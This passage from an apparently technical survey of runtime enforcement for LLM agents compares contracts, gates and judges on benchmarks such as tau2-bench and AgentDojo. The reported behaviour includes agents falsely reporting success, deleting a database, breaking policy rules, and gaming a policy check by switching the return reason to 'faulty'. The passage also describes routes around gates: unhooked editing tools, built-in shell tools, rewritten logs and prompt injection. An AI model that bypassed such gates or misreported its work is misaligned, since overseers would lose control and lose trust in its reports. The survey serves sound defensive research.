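| GPT-4.1 | 52.6 / 88.6 / 46.5 | 40.0 / 42.0 / 28.0 | 19.3 / 16.7 / 12.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38.6 / 23.7 / 13.2 | 26.0 / 14.0 / 14.0 | 17.5 / 2.6 / 2.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.6 / 92.1 / 41.2 | 38.0 / 64.0 / 30.0 | 26.3 / 14.9 / 12.3 |

Claude 3.7 never completed a task reliably without a violation. But between 97% and 99% of its successful traces broke the rule against combining text and a tool call in one message, and Xiao and colleagues also computed its joint score without that rule.

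| Claude 3.7 | pass^4 | joint^4, all rules | joint^4, without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 59.6% | 0% | 59% |
| Airline | 36.0% | 0% | 26% |
| Telecom | 25.4% | 0% | 19% |

In retail, the gap between the two kinds of score almost disappears. In the airline and telecom tasks, the remaining rules still disqualify roughly a quarter of the tasks that the model completed reliably. An agent that looked completely unreliable by the joint score was therefore mostly breaking a rule about message format. The 83% figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably needs a similar correction.

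The rule forbids an agent from writing "I've refunded your kettle" in the same message as the call to `issue_refund`, because the payment may still fail. But it also forbids a message such as "Let me look up your order", which doesn't carry that risk.

### Which violations could cause harm

Counts of violations are a poor measure of risk unless they separate serious violations from trivial ones. In AgentPex's traces, GPT-4.1 combined text with tool calls only 29 times, and o4-mini never did. But o4-mini was the only one of the three models that changed accounts without the required authentication, which it did seven times. Those seven skipped identity checks matter more to a shop than 449 badly formatted messages, because each skipped check could let a stranger change a customer's order.

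How serious other violations are depends on the details. On 11 occasions Claude did a sum itself when the policy required a calculator tool. If the sum is right, nobody is worse off in that run, though the habit will eventually produce a wrong refund. In 46% of o4-mini's successful telecom traces in ContrAgent's replay, the model took an action before looking up the customer's data usage. Whether that is dangerous depends on the action, since resetting a phone setting is easy to undo but a charge for extra data may not be.

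Cao and colleagues give the most useful breakdown. The table shows how the violations in their 131 airline cases were distributed, in per cent.

| Violation | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| action against the policy | 35.1 | 30.4 | 24.2 |
| false statement about the policy | 29.7 | 47.8 | 26.3 |
| false statement about data | 5.4 | 17.4 | 28.4 |
| claimed actions don't match the calls | 18.9 | 2.2 | 14.7 |
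| ignored wish or unanswered question | 10.8 | 2.2 | 6.3 |

A gate on tool calls mainly addresses the first row, which is at most about a third of the violations. Most of the others are in the agent's messages to the customer, and these can also cost money. Mistral made arithmetic errors in refunds and invented flight details, and a customer might book or cancel something because of them. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their score treats all violations as equally serious and suggest weighting them by risk.

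The models in these studies are fairly old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 date from 2025. GPT-5 had the lowest share of corrupt successes, so stronger models may well have fewer. But FORGE still had to block some calls from the somewhat newer models that Palumbo and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5.2, so the problem had not disappeared. Those blocks occurred in both failed and successful runs, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of corrupt success.

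### Fixed rules and model judges on the same records

R-Judge, a benchmark from 2024, tests whether a judge can recognise unsafe behaviour in finished agent transcripts. It has 571 records, 301 unsafe and 270 safe, covering ten types of risk. Since every judge gets the same records, the benchmark allows a direct comparison of fixed rules and language models.

Xiao and colleagues derived seven contracts from R-Judge's list of risk types. ContrAgent reached an average F1 score of 91.8%, with a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 87.0%. That means it caught about 262 of the 301 unsafe records and wrongly flagged about 8 safe ones. The paper reports F1 scores of 74.4% for GPT-4o and roughly 89% for people. GPT-4o did only a little better than a judge that called every record unsafe, which would score 69%.

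The comparison doesn't show that fixed rules are generally better judges. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and the contracts came from the benchmark's own description of the risks, which a company writing rules for its own agent would not have. AgentAuditor, which uses a Gemini 2 model to compare each record with stored examples of earlier judgments, scored higher than ContrAgent. Xiao and colleagues describe the records that ContrAgent missed as semantic, meaning the danger was in the content of a message or argument rather than the pattern of calls.

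Where contracts apply, they are much faster and cheaper. ContrAgent took a median of 0.04 milliseconds per record. AgentPex made about nine model calls per trace, which took 139 seconds and cost roughly two cents. Sharma and colleagues suggest separating the rules that a program can check, such as the format of an argument, from those that require judgment, such as whether a remark is subjective. A program could then handle "no refund before the policy check" and leave "don't mislead the customer about shipping costs" to a model.

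### A compliant run with the wrong result

The opposite of a corrupt success is a run that follows every rule and still fails. Suppose a customer asks the shop to refund a kettle and cancel an unshipped toaster. The agent checks the return policy, gets the customer's agreement and refunds the kettle, but forgets the toaster. No contract forbids this omission, so replaying the trace turns up no violations, but a check of the final database shows that the toaster order is still open.

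Such failures are common in ContrAgent's τ²-bench results. In retail, o4-mini produced four clean traces in 92.1% of tasks, but four clean traces and four correct results in only 41.2%. In 50.9% of tasks, it followed all 37 rules every time but got the result wrong at least once. The same happened in 42.1% of tasks with GPT-4.1. Ranking agents by rule violations alone would put o4-mini first in retail, although it completed fewer tasks reliably than Claude 3.7 or GPT-4.1.

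Model judges that read the trace also miss many failed runs. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of AgentPex's scores could predict which runs τ²-bench would fail. Failed runs scored lower on average (56.9 against 70.2), but a threshold of 65 caught only 48% of them. The transcript often doesn't show that a database entry is wrong, and AgentPex doesn't have the correct final state for comparison.

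Some designs therefore require a run to pass both kinds of test. Cao and colleagues' gated score does this by multiplication, and joint^4 counts only runs that are both correct and clean. With a plain average, an agent that got full marks for the result and zero for authentication would score 50%, which hides the fact that it served an unidentified customer. AgentPex compromises by capping a weighted average at the lowest score on its most critical tests.

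Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, combines fixed rules with model judges in a similar way. A run passes only if it meets both the programmed checks and the model-graded criteria. The programmed checks cover matters such as permissions and whether cited sources exist, while the model grades, for example, the quality of an explanation. Song also allows the verdict "indeterminate" when a grader can't reach a conclusion. For safety rules, an indeterminate verdict counts as a failure. For quality rules, Song excludes the run from the calculation and reports it separately.

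Song uses the same idea to decide whether to release a new version of an agent. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 86% to 91% but makes the agent break a privacy rule in 4% of cases where it previously didn't. The update would pass if it were judged by a single combined score. Song's method tests each scenario repeatedly and requires every run to pass the safety rules, regardless of the other results. The paper describes a methodology but has no controlled experiment, so it offers no evidence that teams who follow it release safer agents.

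Requiring every test to pass also makes the score sensitive to test errors. If each of six tests wrongly fails 2% of good runs, and the errors are independent, a perfect agent would pass all six in 89% of its runs, and its pass^4 would be about 62%. The effect was small in Cao and colleagues' study, where the tests wrongly failed about 2 of GPT-5's roughly 120 successful airline runs. It is likely to be larger for a team with dozens of model-graded criteria.

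### Evidence before a task counts as finished

A combined verdict after the run helps a developer choose an agent or a prompt, but it comes too late to help the customer whose toaster order is still open. Ng and colleagues propose evidence-gated submission, which tests the agent's claim to have finished before the harness accepts it. For each type of task, the developer lists the evidence a finished run must contain, and the harness accepts the task as complete only if the trace has hard evidence satisfying every item.

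For a bug fix, the trace has to contain four events:

1. a record of the changes to the code
2. a run of the developer's test suite
3. the result of that run
4. a commit that links the changed code to the test result

An agent that writes "all tests pass" without running them doesn't meet the second requirement. In the kettle shop, the harness could require a successful result from the payment service and an order record that shows the toaster as cancelled. If either were missing, it would return the task to the agent instead of closing it.

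This is a fixed rule applied to the trace, as in ContrAgent, but the action it controls is ending the task. It helps with obligations such as confirming a refund, because the harness can keep the task open until the confirmation is in the trace. If the agent gives up, the task stays open and a person can take over.

Ng and colleagues collected 32 cases, one of them disputed, in which a model or agent wrongly reported success. For each, they identified the least evidence that would have exposed the false claim. In the best-known case, a New York lawyer filed a brief with six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

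| Evidence | Cases |
|---|---|
| look-up of a cited source | 8 |
| captured log | 8 |
| test run | 7 |
| human approval | 5 |
| state of an outside system | 3 |
| screenshot | 1 |

These judgments were made in hindsight about cases chosen because they went wrong, so they don't show how often agents falsely report success. But they suggest the necessary checks are often simple. Where the agent had already done damage, as when Replit's agent deleted a database, a check at the end would have exposed the false report but not undone the damage.

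Ng and colleagues also examined the public documentation of 12 agent systems to see what they record and whether they use those records to decide when a task is finished. Eleven keep tool outputs, nine keep file changes and seven keep structured logs. Only two have a full gate on completion: OSWorld, which is a benchmark, and GitHub's Copilot agent. Four have a partial gate (Devin, Aider, Anthropic's computer use and Continue.dev), and six, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, have none. The audit covers only what companies had documented, so a product may have had undocumented checks or added some since.

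Copilot's gate can be only as thorough as the automated tests that each project runs on proposed changes. Ng and colleagues cite a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, in which 7.8% of the patches that passed the benchmark's selected tests failed the developers' full test suite.

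## What the enforcement layer must guarantee

A contract has no effect on a call that never reaches the gate. Computer security has dealt with this problem since 1972, when James Anderson's report for the US Air Force described the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource such as a file. A reference monitor must meet three requirements: programs can't bypass it, they can't tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to test and verify completely.

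A gate is a reference monitor for tool calls. Ng and colleagues also apply two related principles to agents. Complete mediation requires every interaction between the model and the world to pass through the harness. Fail-safe defaults mean that the harness denies and escalates any action it doesn't recognise. A reference monitor must also be small enough to verify completely, which favours fixed rules because nobody can completely verify a language model acting as a judge. Even with fixed rules, the trusted code includes everything that intercepts calls and records events, as well as the rule checker.

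### A guarantee with two conditions

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that a call which FORGE's policy denies never runs, provided that two conditions hold:

- **Complete mediation:** the gate intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect.
- **Faithful observation:** the facts given to the gate correctly describe the events, their dependencies, the proposed action and the identity of whoever is acting.

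Complete mediation means that every call waits for a verdict. Faithful observation means that the verdict is the one the policy gives for what actually happened. Together, these guarantee that the gate releases no call that the policy denies.

Whether the two conditions hold depends on the installation. FORGE relies on wrappers around the functions through which an agent acts, including the tool functions of several agent frameworks and two common libraries for web requests. Code that opens a network connection another way bypasses these wrappers. Observation can also fail if a wrapped function starts parallel tasks that send messages of their own. FORGE assumes that it has recorded all of the function's events before anything else uses them, but the gate may decide before those messages are recorded. The guarantee also doesn't cover policies that let the agent modify the gate.

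Benchmark results can't show whether every action an agent takes will go through the enforcement layer. In τ²-bench, the agent can reach the database only through the benchmark's own tools, but a company's agent may have a command line, a browser and several sets of credentials.

### Every route to an effect

In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* (2026), the developer Markus Eisele describes a gap in mediation. He wanted a coding agent to edit source files but not the application's configuration, so he added a hook, a small program that the harness runs before a tool call. He set the hook to run before `write_file`, but the agent made its edits with `apply_diff`, another tool that changes files, so the hook never ran. The edits were harmless, and he noticed the gap only when he read the list of tool calls. He then extended the hook to four editing tools, but it still did not cover shell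 commands.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) reports a similar failure with a gateway on a separate machine. In tests with two agent products, the gateway offered its own checked tools, but the products' built-in shell, file and web tools remained enabled. The model performed the sensitive action with the built-in tools, bypassing the gateway.

Kaptein and colleagues call checking voluntary if the agent itself calls the policy engine and can skip the call, and enforced if the system is built so that no action can run without a check. By this definition, Kodathala's gateway was voluntary as long as the built-in tools remained available. Enforcement is hardest for agents that can write and run code, because they can create new ways to act during a run. Kaptein and colleagues say they assume, rather than prove, that the architecture intercepts these agents' actions.

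An operator can close many routes at once by controlling credentials. Kodathala recommends disabling the overlapping tools, restricting the agent machine's outgoing connections, and keeping passwords and keys in a broker that releases them only for authorised calls. In the kettle shop, the gateway would hold the only key to the payment service, so the service would reject any request that bypassed it. In the PocketOS incident, the agent itself held the token, so a gate on its usual tools might not have been enough.

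Before deployment, a team can test mediation by making the same harmless change through every available tool and confirming that the gate records each attempt. Eisele recommends also checking the files on disk, since testing the hook alone can't reveal a tool that bypasses it. After deployment, the shop can compare the payment service's records with the calls the gate released. Any agent payment without a matching release indicates a way around the gate.

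### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

A gate that the agent can edit gives little protection. Eisele's hook and its settings were files in the project folder. The rule limited the four editing tools to two source folders, so those tools couldn't change the hook, but it didn't apply to shell commands. Kaptein and colleagues raise the same objection to any safeguard inside the agent's own process, because an agent that can write code could in principle write code that bypasses it.

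Kodathala's gateway runs on a machine the agent has no credentials for, so the agent cannot read or change the rules, the users' keys or the stored secrets. An attacker who takes over that machine can still defeat the whole design. Isolation therefore moves the point of attack to a machine that should be easier to protect.

The gate also needs a trustworthy source for the caller's identity. If it relies on the harness to report who is asking, a faulty or compromised harness can name the wrong customer. FORGE's policy engine therefore verifies a certificate, login token or key before it evaluates the rules. In aiAuthZ, each user message carries a signature made with that user's secret key. The signature covers the message, the session, the time and a random number that the gateway accepts only once, so nobody can reuse an old message to gain authority. Each tool call must refer to the latest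 verified message.

Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios, many of which involved false claims of authority. The fully evaluated models refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. With the aiAuthZ gateway, no attack succeeded. In nine case studies from a separate study of live agents, aiAuthZ blocked all nine attacks, while a gate that checked arguments but not identity blocked four. These results apply only to calls that went through the gateway. A signature also can't stop an injected instruction from using the rights of the customer who is logged in.

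Agents can change too. Kaptein and colleagues propose storing a hash of the agent's definition, including its prompt and tools, and comparing it with the running version at the start of each task. A hash is a short value computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. This check catches an unregistered change made before the task, but not one made during it. A direct way to test the gate is to log in with the agent's credentials and try to edit a rule, stop the gate and delete a log entry. All three attempts should fail.

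### The call that runs

Suppose the gate checks a $40 refund for the kettle, and a bug in the harness then sends a $400 refund. The gate's verdict was correct for the call it checked, but the harness sent a different one. This can happen when the gate only returns a verdict and the harness makes the call, as in aiAuthZ's default arrangement. In an optional arrangement, the gateway forwards the permitted call itself, so it can send exactly the data it checked.

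The gate and the tool can also interpret the same text differently. Eisele's rule allowed edits to paths that begin with `src/main/java/`, but a file in that folder can be a symbolic link to a file elsewhere, such as the protected configuration. His script therefore resolves any links in a path before it applies the rule. In general, the gate should check the target that the tool will use.

Approvals need the same precision. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The firm's policy requires a grant, a permission that a separate authorisation server records after a signed-in person approves it. The grant must name the recipient and contain a hash of the attachment. The agent sends a file to a press address, and its log shows that the user clicked "confirm" in the chat window. The click shows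 only that something happened in the agent's own interface. The email breaks the policy because the server has no grant for it.

If the attachment is replaced after approval, its hash changes and a proper grant no longer covers the email. Zhao's policy also lets one grant list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve a batch without approving each email separately. A simple test is to change one argument after approval and confirm that the gate blocks the call.

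### Facts that change after the check

Even a fact that the gate has just read can change before the tool acts. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. For example, the gate finds that order 1042 has no refund, a colleague then issues one, and the agent's refund also goes through, so the customer is refunded twice.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) labelled by hand the 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an earlier call read something that a later call assumed was unchanged. An error could occur in these tasks, but the count does not show how often one did. In tasks such as reading a calendar and then adding a meeting, a stale fact would often do little damage.

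Lilienthal and Hong tried three remedies with an agent based on GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools found 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans.
- Fusing two tools into one removed the model's thinking time between the calls. With all three remedies, the gap shrank from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.

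Fusing is the most useful of the three, but it still leaves a 0.08-second gap in which a colleague's refund can arrive. The payment system can close this gap by checking and acting in a single transaction. For example, the gate could read version 7 of the order and send the refund on the condition that the order is still at version 7. If anyone has changed the order, the payment system rejects the refund and the gate checks again.

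Web pages rarely offer such a condition. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes follow-up work on ten open-source browser agents, in which a page can change after the agent plans a click but before it clicks. The survey lists only two papers on this type of error in agents.

Human approval can make the gap much longer. AEGIS, a gate discussed below, waits up to five minutes for a reviewer, and Lambert's assistant allows ten. A gate should therefore repeat its checks after the approval arrives. A team can test this by holding a refund call at the approval stage, changing the order record in the database, and then approving the call, which should not go through.

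### Two refunds and one limit

Counters and totals have their own time-of-check problem. Suppose the shop's agents may refund at most $500 a day and have already refunded $440. One agent proposes $40 for a kettle while another proposes $35 for a toaster. Each refund fits within the remaining $60, but together they come to $75.

| Step | Event | Paid today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the gate checks the kettle: 440 + 40 = 480, allowed | $440 |
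| 2 | the gate checks the toaster: 440 + 35 = 475, allowed | $440 |
| 3 | the shop pays for the kettle | $480 |
| 4 | the shop pays for the toaster | $515 |

Both checks were correct when the gate made them. The gate can prevent the overrun by reserving the refund amount as part of the check. It adds up the money already paid, the money reserved and the proposed refund, and allows the call only if the total is within the limit.

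| Step | Event | Paid today | Reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the gate checks the kettle: 440 + 0 + 40 = 480, allowed | $440 | $40 |
| 2 | the gate checks the toaster: 440 + 40 + 35 = 515, blocked | $440 | $40 |
| 3 | the shop pays for the kettle | $480 | $0 |

The check and the reservation must be atomic, meaning no other check can happen between them. Otherwise, two agents could both pass the check before either had reserved anything. A database transaction or a lock can provide this.

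*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that such a system keeps

paid + reserved ≤ B

at all times, where B is the limit. The inequality holds at the start. A reservation goes ahead only if the inequality will still hold afterwards, and a payment merely moves money from "reserved" to "paid". The number of agents, their retries and their timing therefore make no difference, as long as every payment has a reservation and doesn't exceed it. The proof covers one budget. If each task has its own limit of $500, ten tasks could pay out $5,000, so the paper adds a further budget that all tasks of the same user share.

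Existing gates handle shared totals differently. ContrAgent restores its counters when it rolls back a rejected call, but Xiao and colleagues define those counters for a single session, so a daily limit across sessions needs a shared store. Kaptein and colleagues describe a reference implementation that shares state between agents, but updates reach all its parts only after a delay. They acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents run at once. A team can test its own gate by repeatedly sending pairs of refunds like these at the same moment and checking the final total.

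Reservations can also cause calls to be refused that would have fit within the budget. In an experiment from *Token Budgets* (2026), three agents share a budget of 60 units for calls to a language model, and each must reserve 31 before its call. Only the first agent gets a reservation, even if its call uses much less, because the system returns the unused part only afterwards. This is less of a problem for refund calls, because the gate knows the exact amount in advance.

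### Retries after a timeout

Suppose the call to refund the kettle times out. As *RetryBench* (2026) explains, the call may have failed before it ran, may still be running, or may have finished without its result being visible yet. Retrying is right in the first case but can cause a duplicate refund in the other two.

Checking whether an action succeeded before retrying it doesn't always prevent duplicates. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to publish an announcement on LinkedIn. The first attempt timed out, so the agent listed the recent posts and then published again. The first post appeared late, resulting in two posts, and the agent reported the task as completed.

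In another run, the same model sent its post to Mastodon with an idempotency key, like the one Xu and colleagues use to identify repeated calls. The first attempt timed out after the post had gone through, so the agent tried again. Only one post appeared, because the service recognised the key.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key as

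k = hash(agent, action, content, time interval)

The harness should store this key with the first attempt. If it recomputed the key a few minutes later, the retry might fall into the next time interval and get a different key. Two separate refunds with identical contents would get the same key within one interval, so the contents should include something that distinguishes them, such as the item's serial number.

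The tool also has to keep the key for as long as a retry might arrive. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a tool that receives the same key again within 24 hours, the default period, returns the stored result of the first call. A retry two days later could create a duplicate. If a service doesn't support keys, *Verified Tool Calls* checks whether the action has succeeded before it retries, but acknowledges that a small chance of duplicates remains.

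For the daily limit, the gate should treat a retry with the same key as the same refund and keep the original $40 reservation. If it released the money after the timeout, another agent could spend it, and the first payment might then go through late. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes an agent runtime that follows this principle for resources such as model calls and computing time. The runtime releases a reservation if the operation certainly never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it counts the full reserved amount as used.

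### When the gate fails

If the gate crashes or doesn't answer in time, the harness can either block every call or let every call through. Kaptein and colleagues consider blocking the only acceptable default where regulations require the guarantee. They also recommend backup systems and monitoring, because blocking means that a fault in the gate stops all agents.

The enforcement layer should block a call when data is missing, just as it should after a crash. Eisele's extended hook blocked the first edit it intercepted, although the file was in an allowed folder. The script looked for the arguments in a field called `input`, as the documentation described, and didn't find them. Blocking was the safe response, and the edits passed once he made the script accept other field names. By default, aiAuthZ blocks any tool that the policy doesn't mention.

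A gate may fail to block a call when the gate itself malfunctions. In Eisele's harness, a hook blocks a call by exiting with code 2. A Python script that crashes usually exits with code 1, so a team using such hooks should test what the harness does when a hook crashes or exceeds its time limit. The test should count the calls that ran, not the error messages.

The gate can also crash after releasing a refund but before recording the result. If it kept the reservation only in memory, it would restart with no record of the refund and might allow another. Agent libOS therefore saves the reservation to permanent storage before dispatch and uses it during recovery. It can't undo an external action whose accounting failed, but the saved reservation shows that the action is still unresolved.

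### The same verdict on replay

Kaptein and colleagues record which version of the policy was in force at each step so that old decisions can be reproduced. A rule change takes effect immediately, so one run may contain decisions made under two versions.

The agent's own steps and the rule version may not be enough to reproduce the gate's decision. The toaster refund failed because another agent had reserved $40, and that reservation isn't in the toaster agent's run. A rule about items that arrived in the last 30 days depends on the date, and a live query depends on what the database contained at that moment. The gate must record all such values in the trace it stores. If the rules use a classifier, as FORGE permits, the trace must also include the classifier's output, since a later version may produce a different one.

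With these values stored, a program can replay a sample of old decisions and report every verdict that differs. A difference means that the gate used something it didn't record, that someone changed a rule without changing its version number, or that the checker has a bug.

### Logs that reveal edits

The replay is only useful if nobody has rewritten the trace. A hash chain can help reveal changes. Each entry eᵢ gets a hash that also depends on the hash of the entry before it:

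hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Suppose entry 2 records that the customer answered "no" to a refund, and entry 3 records the refund. If someone changes the answer to "yes", entry 2 no longer matches h₂. Recomputing h₂ breaks the match at entry 3, because h₃ depends on h₂. But anyone who can write to the whole log can recompute both hashes, and the altered log then looks consistent.

An auditor can detect the edit only if they have the original h₃, or a signature on it, from somewhere the writer can't reach. A signature doesn't help if the signing key is on the machine that holds the log, since an intruder there can sign the altered version. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the related point that a company that controls both the agent and the log is still asking others to trust it.

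*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, periodically signs the latest hash or sends it to a separate service. Someone could still rewrite entries made since the last hash was signed or sent without immediate detection, so the paper suggests signing or sending the hash after every privileged action in high-risk settings.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) stores a combined hash for each batch of events on a public blockchain. In tests with simulated agent activity, the system detected every edit, deletion and reordering of entries, and every attempt to show different histories to different people. It added about 48 microseconds per event, and blockchain fees were $2.30 for 100,000 events in batches of 100. Few companies need a public blockchain for this, however. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that a hash chain on storage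 that can't be overwritten is enough for internal audits, and they recommend a blockchain when organisations in a dispute have not agreed on a neutral party to keep the record.

### Unaltered but untrue

A log that nobody has altered can still be wrong. If the agent records a "yes" that the customer never gave, the hash chain preserves the false entry as reliably as a true one. If the agent doesn't log a refund, the chain shows no gap, because the next entry links to the last one recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, and they don't guarantee the truth of entries written after an intruder has taken over the agent's machine.

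Zhao proves a general limit on what an agent's own log can establish. The argument compares two possible versions of the same month. In one, a person approved every email the agent sent. In the other, the agent also sent one unapproved email and left it out of its log. The log is identical in both, so examining it cannot establish that every email had approval. Signing the entries doesn't help, because the signed entries are identical too.

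A record kept by someone else can separate the two cases. In Zhao's example, the agent's signed log lists three external emails with attachments, while the mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth, but a person may also have sent it from the same account, so the gateway should record which program sent each message. *Hearsay*, a preprint Zhao cites, tested 28 omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

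A well-isolated gate can keep such an independent record, but only of the calls that reach it. To find the others, the shop needs to compare the gate's record with a record of the effects, such as the payment service's own list of refunds. If the service lists a refund that the gate did not release, the agent may have bypassed the gate. If the gate recorded a refund as successful but the service does not list it, the gate may have received a false result.

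### Where to put the gate

A gate can intercept calls inside the agent's process, in the harness, at a network gateway or at the tool, and the decision about each call can be made elsewhere. For example, FORGE's wrappers run in the agent's process, while its policy engine is a separate service.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) divides the work in a similar way. A few lines of code modify the library the agent uses to call its language model. When the model proposes a tool call, the modified library holds it until a gateway returns a verdict. The gateway mainly searches the call's arguments for dangerous patterns, such as database commands that delete tables, rather than checking earlier steps. It blocked all 48 attacks in the developers' own collection and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The paper's threat model excludes calls made outside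 the modified library.

| Position | Example | Main strength | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent's process | FORGE's wrappers, AEGIS's library | can record the conversation and every wrapped call | other code in the process can act without the wrappers |
| harness | Eisele's hook | easy to add, and can cover local file edits | tools missing from the hook's list |
| network gateway | aiAuthZ | the agent can't change it | local actions, and earlier steps that nobody reports to it |
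| tool | Agent-First Tool API | covers every caller, and can check and act in one transaction | steps that involved other tools |

The best place to enforce a rule depends on the rule. The refund tool is the right place to enforce "one refund per order", because it has the current data and also handles requests from the shop's staff. Rules that depend on earlier steps with other tools still need a gate that can read the trace.

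The shop can combine the two. A gate outside the agent's process checks the trace and signs a permit for one refund, listing the order, item, amount, payment method, idempotency key and version of the order. The refund tool pays only if the call has a valid permit and the order still has that version. A call that bypasses the gate has no permit, and changing the amount or the order makes the permit invalid. This works only if the shop controls the tool. If an outside service can't check permits, the shop can let the gate hold the only credential and forward the calls itself, but unless the service supports conditional calls, the order could still change in the short time between the check and the payment.

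## Harm through calls that the rules allow

Even if the kettle shop's gate never releases a call that the contracts forbid, the agent can still cause harm through calls that every contract allows, or without making any tool call.

### Attacks without a malicious call

Xiao and colleagues sorted the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed into two groups. In the larger group, which made up 82% of them, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these injections only distract the agent from the user's task. For example, if an email persuades the agent not to pay a bill, the agent hasn't broken a contract such as "no payment before approval". In other cases, the attacker wants a particular sentence in the agent's reply, such as the hotel recommendation that got past FORGE.

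Better rules about tool calls can't stop either kind of attack. Evidence-gated submission could keep the task open until the bill is paid, but catching the hotel recommendation requires checking its text.

To measure how much harm gets through in text, Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on DTap, a set of simulated applications for testing attacks on agents. In the customer-service and travel applications, attacks whose harm lies in the reply succeeded 41.0% of the time without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it. In the medical application, five kinds of attack still succeeded 21.4% to 37.0% of the time when the attacker addressed the agent directly. One of them makes the agent ignore a patient's allergies. The patient may follow the wrong advice, and a gate on tool calls can't prevent that.

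### Legitimate values in the wrong call

In the other 18% of the missed attacks, the injected text led the agent to make a harmful call with legitimate arguments. In this trial, ContrAgent accepted a recipient if the task's correct solution used it or the simulated environment already contained it. Suppose a user asks a banking agent to pay the plumber, and an injected instruction tells the agent to pay this month's rent a second time. The landlord is a known payee and the amount is the usual one. To block the payment, a contract would have to check whether the user had asked for it or whether the rent had already been paid.

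*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies calls that break an organisation's policy in ways the trace doesn't reveal, because no tool result contains the relevant information. For example, an agent might share a file with a mailing list without any sign that the file is confidential or that the list includes outsiders. The paper's remedy is to check each call against a separate model of the organisation, which someone has to keep up to date. This model records attributes such as a file's sensitivity and permitted audience.

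The model can also rewrite a value before using it in a call. ContrAgent recognises an attacker's address if the agent copies it or puts it inside a longer string. But if a web page spells out the address in words and the model converts it to the usual form, the result no longer matches the text on the page, and ContrAgent may allow the call.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a third verdict, "unknown". Its gate keeps a graph of which data the agent derived, copied or shared, and returns "unknown" if the graph is incomplete for the proposed call. An operator could send such calls to a person. This helps only if the gate can detect that the graph is incomplete, and a recorder that only matches text would miss the rewritten address.

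### Checks made only to satisfy a rule

Even a refund rule that requires `check_return_policy` to return "eligible" can fail if the agent is able to influence the result. Suppose the tool also takes a reason for the return, and the customer has simply changed their mind:

```
check_return_policy(1042, kettle, "unwanted")  -> not eligible
check_return_policy(1042, kettle, "faulty")    -> eligible
issue_refund(1042, kettle, $40)
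```

The second check succeeded and was for the right order and item, so the refund passes. Refusals that identify the missing step may even encourage this behaviour. The shop could prevent it by taking the reason from a form the customer fills in.

An agent can also make a required check and ignore the result. A hospital might require its agent to read a patient's allergy list before ordering a drug. An agent that finds penicillin on the list and orders penicillin anyway has followed the rule. A stricter contract would compare the drug with the list, which is easy if the list contains standard drug names and much harder if the allergy appears only in a doctor's notes.

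### Actions outside the vocabulary

Barke and Murali give an example in which the log has no event for the harmful action. A contract lets an agent answer an email it has read unless the sender uses a no-reply address. The log records only reading and sending emails, so the agent can leak a password between reading an email and answering it without violating the contract.

Denying everything that the rules don't explicitly permit blocks a leak only if the leak is a separate action, such as an upload to a website. Barke and Murali suggest giving the agent permission only to read and answer emails, so that the leak falls outside its permitted capabilities. But if the agent writes the password into its answer, it is still sending a permitted email.

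Default denial can also block a lot of useful work. LeanGuard refuses any call without a matching permit. In the DTap trial, agents could read the customer's own records and public data but couldn't change anything. The table shows the results as percentages.

| | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks completed, all seven domains | 53.1 | 12.5 |
| Harmless tasks completed, telecom only | about 75 | about 75 |
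| Successful direct attacks, all seven domains | 57.9 | 5.9 |
| Successful direct attacks, telecom only | 55.1 | 2.4 |
| Successful attacks through tool results, all seven domains | 22.3 | 3.8 |

Telecom lost nothing because its harmless tasks rarely required a change. In travel, finance and law, tasks that required one failed, and in medicine the agent couldn't even register a patient. Much of the loss comes from these very strict permits. A company would permit some changes, which would let the agent finish more tasks but also give attackers more changes to exploit. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the trial therefore overstates the protection.

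Some tools, such as a general shell, are hard to permit because a permit for the whole tool would cover both listing a folder and deleting a database. Of the calls that LeanGuard stopped during attacks, 13% used tools like this, whose effects it couldn't determine.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Even if the list of permitted calls is complete, they may cause harm in combination. Besides the 5G scheduling agent, Lotfi and colleagues describe a hospital agent that discharges several patients earlier than planned. Each decision is justified on its own, but together they violate the overall observation period that the treatment guidelines require.

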